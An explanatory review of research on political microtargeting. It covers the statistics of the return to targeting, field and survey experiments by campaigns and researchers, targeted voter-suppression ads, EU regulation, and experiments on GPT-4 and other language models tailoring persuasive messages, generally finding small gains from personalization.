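How much targeting could add depends on how often the best message differs from person to person, and by how much. It could add nothing, or it could win several times as many people as the best single message. Experiments with American campaigns have found small average effects and little sign of large differences between groups of voters, which suggests that targeting would add little. But these experiments can only compare groups that researchers thought to measure, so they don't show how much a campaign could gain from knowing each individual much better.

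### The return to targeting as a formula

Let τₘ(*x*) stand for the effect of message *m* on person *x*, such as the rise in that person's chance of voting for the tram, in percentage points. The return to targeting, meaning what targeting adds to the single best message, is then:

E[maxₘ τₘ(*x*)] − maxₘ E[τₘ(*x*)]

E means the average over the population, and maxₘ means the highest value among the available messages. The left side is the average effect if the campaign sends each person the message that works best on them, and the right side is the average effect if it sends everybody the single message that works best on average.

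The difference is never negative, because a person's best message moves them at least as much as a single message sent to everyone. It is zero when the same message is best for every person, even if some people are far easier to persuade than others.

In the invented tram city, the lively advertisement led by three points (*a*) among extraverts, and the quiet one led by two points (*b*) among introverts. If *p* is the share of extraverts, targeting gains (1 − *p*)*b* across the city compared with sending everyone the lively advertisement, and *pa* compared with sending everyone the quiet one. Without personality data, the campaign would send everyone the better of the two, so the return to targeting is the smaller of these gains. With the city split evenly, the gains are 1 and 1.5 points, so the return is one point, as before. If only one resident in ten were introverted, the return would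 fall to 0.2 points, because targeting would change which advertisement people received for only 10% of the city.

A campaign can also choose to send some voters nothing, which has an effect of zero, so a message that does nothing on average can still be worth targeting. If an advertisement raises support by three points among half the voters and lowers it by three points among the rest, sending it to everyone has no average effect, but sending it only to the first half raises support by 1.5 points overall.

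### Many messages and imperfect predictions

Now suppose that a campaign has *K* messages that are equally good on average. The effect of each one on a person varies around that average independently, following a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. Finding a person's best message is then like drawing *K* random numbers from the curve and keeping the highest. Perfect targeting adds *s* times the average value of that highest draw:

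| Number of messages | Gain from perfect targeting |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 × *s* |
| 4 | 1.03 × *s* |
| 10 | 1.54 × *s* |
| 100 | 2.51 × *s* |

The figure for two messages follows from the fact that the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The gap between two independent draws averages 2*s*/√π, or 1.13*s*, and half of that is 0.56*s*.

The gain is proportional to *s* but grows slowly with the number of messages. Going from ten messages to a hundred raises the gain by about 60%. So if people respond to messages in much the same way, a campaign that can write them cheaply gains much less than it might expect.

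No campaign knows these effects exactly. If its predictions correlate with the true effects at ρ, it gets a fraction ρ of the possible gain, as in the earlier case where the benefit of a matched message grew in proportion to a trait. With ten messages, an *s* of one point and a ρ of 0.4, targeting adds about 0.6 points instead of 1.54. This ρ will usually be lower than the correlation between a personality score and the trait it measures, because even a perfectly measured trait predicts responses imperfectly.

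These figures are on the high side for two reasons. First, someone who responds well to one advertisement for a candidate will probably respond well to the others, so there is less to gain from choosing between them. If a person's responses to any two messages correlate at *r*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Second, messages are rarely equally effective on average. With two messages and an *s* of one point, the gain falls from 0.56 points to 0.20 if one message is a point better on average, and to 0.05 if it is two points better.

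### Average effects close to an election

Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) pooled 40 field experiments in which real campaigns tried to persuade voters through letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements. Contact within the last two months of a general election raised support by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, with a margin of error from −0.29 to 0.55 points. The paper's nine original studies of door-to-door canvassing also found an average effect of about zero.

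Campaign contact had larger effects in other settings. It raised support by about three points in votes on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by. Early in a general election campaign, it raised support by about two points when measured immediately, but the effect had disappeared in the studies that measured it again later. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and that most can choose by party.

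An average effect near zero could have two explanations, with different implications for targeting. If nearly every voter is immovable, every τₘ(*x*) is close to zero, and even perfect knowledge of voters would gain a campaign almost nothing. If a message wins some voters and loses others, those effects cancel out in the average, but a campaign could exploit them by targeting.

Kalla and Broockman describe a case of the second kind. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers from Working America, the organisation they studied, left flyers attacking the Republican governor for supporting a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. Support for his Democratic opponent appeared to rise among Black voters and fall among white voters. Working America had not foreseen this, and it removed many white voters from its lists after seeing the results.

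In another exception, an abortion-rights group in Oregon surveyed voters before the 2008 Senate election and sent letters only to those who said they were pro-choice. The letters said that the Republican senator did not consistently share their view, and they raised support for his opponent by 3.9 points. In a shorter summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman estimate that Working America won an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state by using earlier experiments to choose whom to visit.

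Kalla and Broockman warn that these exceptions could be flukes. The evidence on Working America's later, better-targeted visits also comes from tracking the opinions of visited and unvisited voters who were not randomly assigned. If the effects are real, they show that some groups can be persuaded even when the average voter barely moves. But they provide little support for psychographic targeting, because the campaigns selected voters by race, stated views on abortion, or how similar voters had responded in an experiment.

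### Better advertisements or better matches

Pretesting means testing several advertisements and sending everyone the winner. It exploits differences between advertisements, and there is much better evidence on these than on the differences between people that targeting exploits.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments that 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns had run through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. More than 500,000 people watched either one of 617 campaign advertisements or an unrelated public service video, then reported their opinions of the candidates or how likely they were to vote for them. The researchers had every experiment of this kind that the company had run, so the campaigns could not hide disappointing results. After removing random noise, they estimated both the average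 effect on vote choice and how much advertisements differed:

| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation between advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly congressional and state races | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidency | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

An advertisement one standard deviation above the average is thus about 50% more persuasive than a typical one. These advertisements are hard to identify in advance. Hewitt and colleagues tested features such as tone, emotion and the kind of messenger, and almost none consistently predicted success from one set of elections to the next.

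In their simulations, a Senate campaign with $5 million to spend on advertising and testing gained about 15,000 votes by pretesting its advertisements, on top of the 25,000 that advertising would have won without pretesting. A campaign with $1 million gained about 1,600 on top of 5,000. These figures assume that an advertisement's advantage over others in a survey carries over to a real election, which nobody has tested for a large set of advertisements.

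Targeting adds less when a campaign has already pretested its advertisements. Suppose each advertisement has a general strength, which varies between advertisements with standard deviation *A*, and an additional effect particular to each person, which varies with standard deviation *B*. A perfect pretest of ten advertisements gains 1.54 × *A*. Perfect targeting gains 1.54 × √(*A*² + *B*²), because for any one person the two kinds of variation combine into a wider bell curve. Targeting therefore adds the difference between these gains, which is 1.54 × (√(*A*² + *B*²) − *A*).

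For the 2020 presidential race, *A* was about 0.3 points, so a perfect pretest of ten advertisements would add 0.46 points to the average effect of 0.8 points. The following table shows how much targeting would add beyond that for different values of *B*, which nobody has measured.

| Spread between people (*B*) | Added by perfect targeting | Added by targeting with predictions that correlate at 0.4 |
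|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | 0.05 points | 0.01 points |
| 0.3 points | 0.19 points | 0.04 points |
| 1 point | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 3 points | 4.2 points | 1.4 points |

If people's responses to an advertisement vary as much as advertisements' average effects do, perfect targeting adds less than half as much as pretesting. Targeting with imperfect predictions achieves only about a fifth of that gain, because a rough guess about a person seldom justifies giving up the strongest advertisement. It would achieve 40% if the advertisements were equally good on average. Targeting adds more than pretesting only if people's responses vary much more than advertisements' average effects do. If responses had a spread of three points, the average advertisement would put off about four people in ten.

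### How similar are different groups of voters?

The best-known evidence that people respond alike to political advertisements comes from experiments by Coppock and colleagues on the 2016 presidential election. Seeing one advertisement moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for people in battleground states and elsewhere. The researchers concluded that campaigns should think carefully before paying for expensive targeting.

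Effects described as "similar" could still differ a fair amount. In one analysis, advertisements moved Democrats 1.1 points more than Republicans, with a margin of error from about −0.9 to 3.1. The experiments therefore make very large differences between the parties unlikely, but a difference several times the average effect would still fit the data.

They did find one partial case of matching. Democrats responded more strongly to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, though Republicans did not respond more strongly to their own side's. This could help a Democratic campaign decide whom to reach, but not which message to use, since it would never run its opponent's advertisements.

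Hewitt and colleagues also found similar average effects for men and women, and somewhat larger ones for independents than for partisans. However, two groups can have the same average response and still prefer different advertisements. Tests of tailored wording look for such differences more directly, and the results have been discouraging. Hewitt tested messages worded to suit particular groups in *What's at stake in political messaging?* (2022) and found that the expected differences between groups were "at best unreliable", with mixed results across issues.

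### What group comparisons miss

Suppose researchers test the two tram advertisements on younger and older residents, and half of each age group is extraverted. In both age groups, the lively advertisement raises support by 2.5 points and the quiet one raises it by 2. The researchers would find no difference between young and old and might conclude that targeting is useless, even though targeting by extraversion would add one point.

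Coppock and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They did not measure personality, because they spent their budget on many short surveys instead of fewer long ones. They added that even if personality had made no difference, they would not have claimed that everyone responds alike, since other researchers might find a trait that matters.

Measuring more traits helps, but researchers still cannot observe how a message affects each individual. A person either sees the advertisement before voting or does not, so nobody can observe both outcomes. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) works out how much an experiment can still establish. Suppose 50% of people support a candidate without seeing an advertisement and 50.8% do after seeing it. The advertisement may have won over 0.8% of people and lost nobody. Or it may have won over the 50% of people who were not supporters and lost another 49.2% who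 were. Both possibilities produce the same experimental results, and a larger sample would not distinguish them.

Traits that predict how people vote can rule out the more extreme possibilities. Suppose half of these people are Democrats, 95% of whom support the candidate without the advertisement, and half are Republicans, 5% of whom do. The advertisement adds 0.8 points in each party. It can have lost the candidate at most 4.2% of Democrats, because only 4.2% of Democrats who saw it don't support the candidate, and at most 5% of Republicans, because only 5% were supporters to begin with. The most it can have lost overall falls from 49.2% to 4.6%, and the most it can have won falls from 50% to 5.4%, which is still nearly seven times the average effect.

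Real data can leave even more uncertainty. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) applied similar methods to trials of microcredit, small loans for people with little access to banks. In Bosnia, the share of participants whose business profits fell because of the loans could have been anywhere between 1% and 92%, and using participants' characteristics barely narrowed the range. In Egypt, the same step raised the minimum from 1% to 25%, revealing losses that a simple comparison would have missed, but the maximum was still 83%.

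Researchers can narrow the range considerably by assuming that a message never puts anyone off. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) calls this plausible for persuasive messages and shows that it reduces the range to a single number. In the example, the advertisement must then have won exactly 0.8% of people. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2025) uses similar assumptions to study televised election debates and finds that even the highest estimates of the debates' effect are modest. But the North Carolina flyer apparently drove white voters away, so it is not always safe to assume that a message puts no one off.

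Even where it holds, the return to targeting can be large. If a campaign has one advertisement that wins 0.8% of people and loses nobody, targeting wins no extra votes, though it saves the cost of reaching everyone else. With ten such advertisements, the return depends on whether they win the same people. If they do, perfect targeting still wins only 0.8%. If each wins a different 0.8%, perfect targeting wins 8%, which is 7.2 points more than showing everyone the same advertisement. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with an experiment that shows each person one advertisement. If the persuadable people are spread evenly across age groups, sexes and parties, each advertisement's effect will be 0.8 points in every group in both cases.

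The true figure is probably much closer to the low end. All ten advertisements promote the same candidate, so someone persuaded by one is likely to be open to several others. Kalla and Broockman's account of settled voters also implies that most people would resist all ten close to an election. Part of each person's response may be unpredictable too. If an advertisement would persuade someone on a Tuesday but not on a Wednesday, even a detailed profile might not help. These are reasons to expect a modest return, but none comes from observing how individuals respond to different messages.

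Kallus also proves that when a campaign uses the traits it has measured to choose between two messages, the data can never rule out that this choice already gives everyone their better message. Except in unusual cases, the data also can't rule out that some people get the worse one. To find out whether there is more to gain, researchers have to measure something new about people and test whether the best message varies with it. Tappin and colleagues gained no extra persuasion when they targeted people by several attributes instead of one, according to MIT News. This suggests that adding those attributes doesn't help, but attributes they did not measure still might.

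## How much has political targeting added when it was measured?

In the most favourable test so far, a survey experiment on two policy issues, choosing a political advertisement for each person was about 70% more persuasive than sending everyone the single best one. The advantage disappeared when the same researchers tried another kind of targeting. The largest field experiments measured the total effect of targeted advertising and did not compare it with an untargeted campaign. One found turnout changes of less than half a percentage point, and another found no detectable change in opinions of the candidates.

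### Letting a model choose the advertisement

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) used a model to choose among video advertisements, rather than writing messages for particular kinds of people. One set of videos supported the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's immigration bill, and the other opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.

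In the first stage, more than 23,000 people either watched one randomly chosen video or read only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the answers to find the video that worked best on average and to train the model. In the second stage, they randomly assigned over 5,000 new people to watch the model's choice, the best video or a random video, or to read only the basic information. Testing on new people prevented chance patterns in the first-stage answers from inflating the results for the model's choice or the best video.

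The videos the model chose moved people about 70% more than the single best video did. The gain in points depends on how far the best video moved people. Targeting would add about two points if the best video raised support by three points on a 100-point scale, and 0.7 points if it raised support by one. An experiment of this size cannot measure such differences precisely. If the researchers split 5,000 people equally between the four conditions, and the answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 2.4 points either way. Adjusting for participants' characteristics would narrow that margin, but it would be wider if each issue were analysed separately.

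The advantage was larger on immigration, where targeting was more than twice as persuasive as the best single video, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarised the research. On basic income, the advantage must therefore have been less than 70%.

The model used between one and four facts about each person, and one fact, such as party, worked as well as several. Party may already capture most of the differences that matter, and the model may also have had too little data to learn finer distinctions. Suppose 10,000 people tested 20 videos on one issue, with 500 people seeing each video. Dividing those 500 by party leaves about 250 in each group, while dividing them by four yes-or-no characteristics leaves about 31. With the same spread of answers, the margin of error on a group's average grows from under four points to more than ten, which is far larger than most advertising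 effects. Machine-learning models reduce this problem by sharing information between similar groups, but don't eliminate it. A persuader with much more data might gain something from the extra characteristics. Few campaigns have that much, since the Swayable experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed had about 3,400 participants each on average.

Tappin and colleagues then tested whether a campaign gains by choosing which issue to raise with each person, using videos that all argued for left-wing positions. They found no evidence that tailoring the issue beat sending everyone the same well-tested advertisement, although it clearly beat sending untested ones. A campaign that can afford either to test its advertisements or to buy data on voters, but not both, should therefore test its advertisements.

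### Large effects in a small group

Jacobs-Harukawa used a similar method six days before the 2020 presidential election and reported much larger effects. The first 1,500 participants each saw one of five real Trump advertisements attacking Joe Biden, chosen at random. Jacobs-Harukawa used their answers to model how opinions of Biden varied with the advertisement and nine characteristics, including age, income, state and ideology. The next 900 participants each saw the advertisement that the model predicted would lower their opinion of Biden most.

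Targeting made no detectable difference among participants as a whole. But among the 586 who favoured neither party and had not yet voted, it raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 points and lowered the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points. Jacobs-Harukawa estimated that a shift of that size could have reversed the result in Arizona, where 35% of voters belonged to neither party and Biden won by 0.3 points.

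These effects look too large. In the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, seeing a campaign advertisement instead of an unrelated one moved vote choice by 0.7 points. Here, replacing one attack on Biden with another apparently moved it ten times as much. With five equally strong advertisements, perfect targeting gains 1.16 times the spread in people's responses. A gain of 7.1 points would therefore require a spread of about six points even if the model predicted every response perfectly, and about 15 points if its predictions correlated at 0.4 with the truth.

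Chance probably explains at least part of the result. Jacobs-Harukawa tested three outcomes in each of three groups, and only these two of the nine estimates were statistically significant. Judging by their significance levels, both have margins of error of at least five points either way. The voting result fell just short of significance under another standard analysis, and the effect on dislike shrank to 5.4 points when the analysis included people who had already voted.

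The design also has a weakness. The first people to take the survey formed the comparison group and later ones formed the targeted group, so the groups could have differed for reasons unrelated to the advertisements. However, the changeover took less than an hour, and checks found no sign of a difference. Using random advertisements as the baseline probably mattered little here. Jacobs-Harukawa chose the five advertisements because they suited different audiences and seemed about equally strong, and attributed 98% of the effect to giving people the right one. That choice also favoured targeting, since a campaign has less to gain from targeting when one advertisement is much stronger than the rest.

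A British experiment on climate policy found that targeting did worse than one message for everyone. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) built messages from interchangeable parts, such as a promise of jobs or energy security and policies on homes and transport. In March 2025, a representative sample of UK adults chose between randomly assembled messages, shown in pairs. The researchers combined the most popular parts into one broad message and trained a model to assemble a separate message for each person.

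In a second sample, the broad message raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52%, clearly more than the individual messages did. The individual messages worked better only among people who already favoured climate action. The broad message was based on everybody's choices, while each individual message depended on an uncertain prediction about one person.

Support fell more when people saw messages the model predicted they would dislike than it rose when they saw messages the model predicted they would like. Sorace and colleagues concluded that the technique suits campaigns against a policy better than campaigns for one. A climate sceptic could use it to show each voter the policies they would most resent.

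### What a whole campaign achieved

Voters on Facebook can scroll past advertisements that survey participants would have to look at. Acronym, a left-leaning American organisation, spent $8.9 million on targeted advertising against Trump in 2020 and withheld the advertisements from a random group of voters. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) used official records to compare turnout in the two groups.

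In five battleground states, Acronym used commercial scores to find voters who might support either candidate, were neither certain nor very unlikely to vote, and either paid little attention to politics or probably had no degree. Over eight months, it ran 536 different advertisements, which appeared on the average reached voter's screen a total of 754 times. Critics of earlier field experiments had complained that one or two advertisements were too few to show an effect, but that complaint does not apply here.

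Turnout was 54.6% in both groups. After adjustments, the estimated effect was a fall of 0.06 points, with a margin of error from −0.30 to 0.17. The researchers then divided voters by their Trump support score, a commercial estimate from 0 to 100 of how likely a person was to support him:

| Trump support score | Voters | Change in turnout, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 | 522,918 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
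| 40–50 | 485,371 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50–60 | 478,333 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 60–70 | 512,660 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

A margin of error is about two standard errors either way, so only the rise among the strongest Biden leaners approaches significance on its own. The researchers' main evidence is the 0.7-point gap between the first and last groups, with a margin of error that runs from zero to 1.4 points. They had planned to compare registered Democrats with registered Republicans, but the records lacked a party for 72% of voters. They switched to the scores after seeing early-voting data but before seeing final turnout.

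If the gap is real, the same campaign affected different voters differently. But Biden benefits both from fewer votes by Trump leaners and from more votes by Biden leaners, so Acronym had no reason to leave either group out. At most, knowing the scores could have saved it money on the two middle groups.

The effect was also expensive. Acronym spent about $2.70 per eligible voter, or roughly $670 for each extra vote cast by someone in the first group. Not all those votes went to Biden. If a score of 35 means a 35% chance of supporting Trump, 100 extra voters would add only 30 votes to Biden's lead, at a cost of over $2,200 each. The true cost would be lower if the advertisements also changed which candidate people chose, which turnout records don't show. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertising changed turnout enough to affect the 2016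 election.

Another experiment, run with Meta's cooperation, removed political advertisements from people's feeds. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the six weeks before the 2020 election. One randomly chosen group on each platform saw no political advertisements. Another group on Facebook saw none that were "list-targeted", meaning aimed at people on an advertiser's list, visitors to its website or users whom Facebook judged similar to them. Other Facebook users in the study saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week, most of them list-targeted.

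Neither kind of removal had a detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarisation. Removing only list-targeted advertisements appeared to increase votes for Trump, which would suggest that those advertisements had been helping Biden. But removing all political advertisements had no such effect, and the apparent increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

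The advertising may still have been worth its price. Allcott and colleagues could not rule out a gain of up to 30 votes per $1,000, while an earlier study of television advertising estimated a gain of about six votes for the same amount. Their experiment also measured only the effect of removing targeted advertisements. To measure what targeting added, they would have had to replace those advertisements with the same campaign's best untargeted one.

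### Turnout, registration and voter suppression

Campaigns also use targeted advertising to get people to register and vote, which should be easier than changing their views. Unan and colleagues (2024), in *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration*, ran three field experiments on platforms including Instagram and Snapchat and found no effect on registration. They also summarise earlier American trials, the first of which, on Facebook, raised turnout by about 0.5 percentage points. A later trial aimed at millennials worked only in competitive districts, and another found no average effect.

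Researchers who observe which advertisements people see, rather than assigning them, have reported larger effects. Young Mie Kim of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led one such study, *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026). According to On Wisconsin, the university's alumni magazine, more than 10,000 Americans installed an app that recorded every advertisement they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. Those who saw Facebook messages discouraging voting were 1.9% less likely to vote than those who did not. The most common message called for a boycott of the election.

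PsyPost's *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* reports that the messages went disproportionately to non-white voters in battleground states who lived in counties with large minority populations. Kim's team weighted the people who saw the messages and those who didn't so that the two groups matched on characteristics such as age, income, education and ideology. But the advertisers, or Facebook's software, may have picked people who were already losing interest in voting, in ways that these characteristics miss. Suppose disengaged people are 30 points less likely to vote than similar engaged people. If they made up 26% of those who saw the messages and 20% of the rest, turnout would be 1.8 points lower among those who saw the messages, even if the messages had no effect.

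*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts* argues that studies of average effects can miss harm to the people a campaign singles out. The criticism is fair, and the paper cites the Acronym experiment as an example of differences hidden by the average. But those differences were much smaller than 1.9 points, even after eight months of advertising. The messages also differed, since Acronym's attacked Trump and did not tell anybody to stay at home. An experiment that tried to stop randomly chosen people from voting could settle the question, but it would be unethical.

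### Wrong people, high prices and new rules

Real campaigns often fail to reach the people they choose. Acronym uploaded voters' contact details to Facebook, which reported finding accounts for about 60% of them. Some of those accounts probably belonged to other people. Researchers surveyed users and compared their stated ages with the voter file. The age groups agreed for about 82% overall but for only 59 to 64% of younger voters, according to the supplement to *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. Prioritizing mobile numbers and personal email addresses over names and postal addresses made the matches slightly more accurate. If every disagreement about age meant that Facebook had matched the wrong person, only about half of the intended voters received the advertisements.

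The turnout figures already include these failures, because Aggarwal and colleagues compared everyone Acronym meant to reach with everyone it meant to leave out. Their best guess is that being on the list raised a voter's chance of seeing the advertisements by 60 percentage points. Dividing the turnout effects by 0.6 suggests that seeing the advertisements raised turnout by about 0.7 points among the strongest Biden leaners and lowered it by 0.5 points among the strongest Trump leaners. Better matching would therefore have helped Acronym, but the effects would still have been small.

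Campaigns also get little feedback on how their advertisements affect votes. Acronym's surveys during the campaign measured only what people said about the candidates. Acronym also did not save a full list of the voters it had assigned to receive advertisements, so the researchers had to use a partial list that an employee happened to have kept. That list left out everyone over 55.

A higher price per person can cancel out the gain from targeting. If targeting makes an advertisement 70% more persuasive but doubles the cost of reaching each person, a campaign with a fixed budget reaches half as many people and persuades 15% fewer. Worse data can also reduce the gain. *Overwhelming targeting options* found that click rates fell more for narrow audiences than for broad ones after Apple began letting iPhone users refuse tracking by apps. In interviews for *Precision Paradox* (Ahmadi, Abou Nabout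 and Skiera, 2025), some professionals who set up these campaigns favoured very narrow audiences, while others wanted to avoid targeting altogether.

Under EU Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, online political advertisers can use personal data to target people only if the data came from those people and they explicitly agreed to this use. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and political opinions. Personality is not on that list, but a campaign would still need consent to use it. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect, so campaigns there lost the two largest platforms for targeting voters.

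### Finding supporters

Targeting is more clearly useful when a campaign is looking for people who already agree with it. Suppose a reminder to vote raises turnout by half a percentage point among everyone who receives it, and a city has 100,000 supporters of the tram and 100,000 opponents. Sending it to everyone adds 500 votes to each side, which doesn't help the campaign. Sending it only to supporters adds 500 votes to the campaign's lead. If a fifth of the 100,000 people it contacts are actually opponents, its lead still grows by 300. The campaign needs to know which side people are on, but it doesn't need to know anything about their personalities.

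American campaigns appear to use targeting largely in this way. Allcott and colleagues found that most presidential ads on Facebook went to the party's own supporters, and that independents saw fewer political ads than anyone else. About 46% of the presidential ads that users saw were meant to raise money, compared with 26% that were meant to persuade. Fundraising also gives campaigns feedback that they don't get on votes, because they can see who donated and ask similar people next.

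The advertisements' effect on donations is less certain. Allcott and colleagues detected none, but their margin of error extends to about $2,200 in donations for each $1,000 spent. Targeting likely donors saves a campaign from paying to ask its opponents for money, but some of those donors would have given anyway.

Small groups may benefit even more from finding supporters. In *Benefits of Microtargeting To Free Speech And Democracy*, an explainer from the American advocacy group Institute for Free Speech, Baiocco (2021) argues that targeting makes it much cheaper for people with unpopular or little-known views to find each other. Without targeting, a new movement with few members and little money would waste most of a national advertising campaign on people uninterested in joining.

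Targeting can also keep ads away from people who would object to them. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes research by Ribeiro and colleagues on Facebook ads that Russia's Internet Research Agency targeted by ethnicity, using people's interests as a proxy. When the researchers showed the ads to a representative sample of voters, people from the targeted ethnic group were less likely than others to notice misinformation in them and less likely to say they would report them.

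## What happens when an AI system does the tailoring?

A language model that tailors its argument to the person it is addressing usually persuades them about as well as one given no information about them. In the largest experiment, personal information increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 percentage points, while the average conversation with a model moved opinions by 9.4 points. Some smaller experiments found larger gains, but in others the tailored arguments were less persuasive.

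This roughly matches the record of human campaigns, which suggests that a good broad message should produce most of the persuasive effect and personal data should add little. AI systems could have been different, since they can write a new message for every reader and reply to what that reader says. Testing the prediction requires comparing the tailored message with the same system's best untailored one.

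### Messages written for one reader

Hackenburg and Margetts made that comparison in their 2024 experiment with GPT-4, which tailored its messages using between one and nine facts about the reader. Averaged across NATO and the other three issues, the messages moved opinion by these amounts relative to a control group:

| Message from GPT-4 | Effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Untailored | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader's true attributes | 4.83 |
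| Tailored to false attributes | 3.12 |

The difference between the tailored and untailored messages could be due to chance. Its significance level suggests a margin of error from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8, so this kind of tailoring is unlikely to help much, though a gain of half a point would fit the data. Messages based on nine facts did no better than messages based on one.

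Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best argument for a policy may have nothing to do with the reader's age or religion. GPT-4 may also be wrong about what members of a group believe, or it may get the typical view right but write to a stereotype that ignores disagreement within the group, such as among Democrats.

Matz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same year, from four studies with 1,788 participants. They tailored messages to psychological traits, which are closer to what psychographic campaigns claim to use. In the first study, OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote iPhone ads from one-line prompts, such as a request for an ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants saw that ad beside one for people who are "reserved and quiet", and marked on a scale which was more effective.

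People tended to favour the advertisement that matched their openness, conscientiousness or extraversion, but not their agreeableness. A repeat with 471 people gave the same pattern with smaller effects. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the advertisements to different personalities made no detectable difference.

Both advertisements in each pair were tailored, so these results don't show that either would beat a broad one. Suppose the tram campaign had a third advertisement, written for a general audience, that persuaded extraverts better than the lively one and introverts better than the quiet one. A study that offered people only the lively and quiet versions would still find a clear preference for the matching one, but the campaign should send everyone the third. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matz and colleagues found gains over non-personalized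 messages on other outcomes too, including willingness to pay or donate, which are closer to behaviour than a rating is.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used an untailored baseline and gave the model more information. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on politics in school classrooms. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion. Some participants read a generic message, while others read one that GPT-4 had tailored using their views on the issue and facts such as their religion, occupation, income, home city and party. Two more groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4.

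With one exception, every approach moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points compared with the control groups. Participants also became more willing, by a similar amount, to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for. The tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about two points but might have missed anything below 1.5.

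Argyle and colleagues also examined what GPT-4 had written. The tailored messages differed from the generic ones in wording, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments largely overlapped, even when GPT-4 had a long list of facts about the reader. The experiments are therefore better evidence about tailored presentation than about what would happen if a model found a different argument for each person.

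### What the 81% figure compares

The most quoted figure in favour of AI personalization comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people each debated a social or political question online with either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers assigned each participant a side to argue, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

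Salvi and colleagues measured how much each kind of opponent raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent's side, compared with a human who had no personal information:

| Opponent | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% |

Only the first figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 81% rise in odds means that personalized GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where it and the human were equally persuasive. It does not mean that 81% more people were persuaded, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

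The 81% figure therefore combines any advantage GPT-4 has over human debaters with any advantage it gets from personal information. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 isolates the second part. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts it at a 48.7% rise, with a margin of error from −2.9% to +127.6%, which is not statistically significant. The original paper reported the difference as significant because of a calculation error, and the correction withdrew the claim that personalized GPT-4 had strongly outperformed the unpersonalized version.

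The corrected result is inconclusive but still fairly favourable to personalization. Converted in the same way as the headline figure, it means the personalized version would be more persuasive about 60% of the time, with a margin from 49% to 69%. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, but an experiment would need about 350 with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 48.7% rise in odds.

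The misreading has affected later research. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used the 81.2% figure to choose their sample size, describing it as an increase "with personalization". They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. One group read neutral texts, and the others read texts that AI models had tailored to each reader's profile.

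GPT-4 had a profile of each reader, but its tailored texts changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. A much smaller model became more persuasive, by about 0.3 standard deviations, after the researchers trained it on a collection of persuasive arguments. No group read untailored arguments, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the profiles.

### Where a chatbot's persuasiveness comes from

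*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared personalization with other ways of making a model more persuasive. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 models, which argued about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The study measured the total effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

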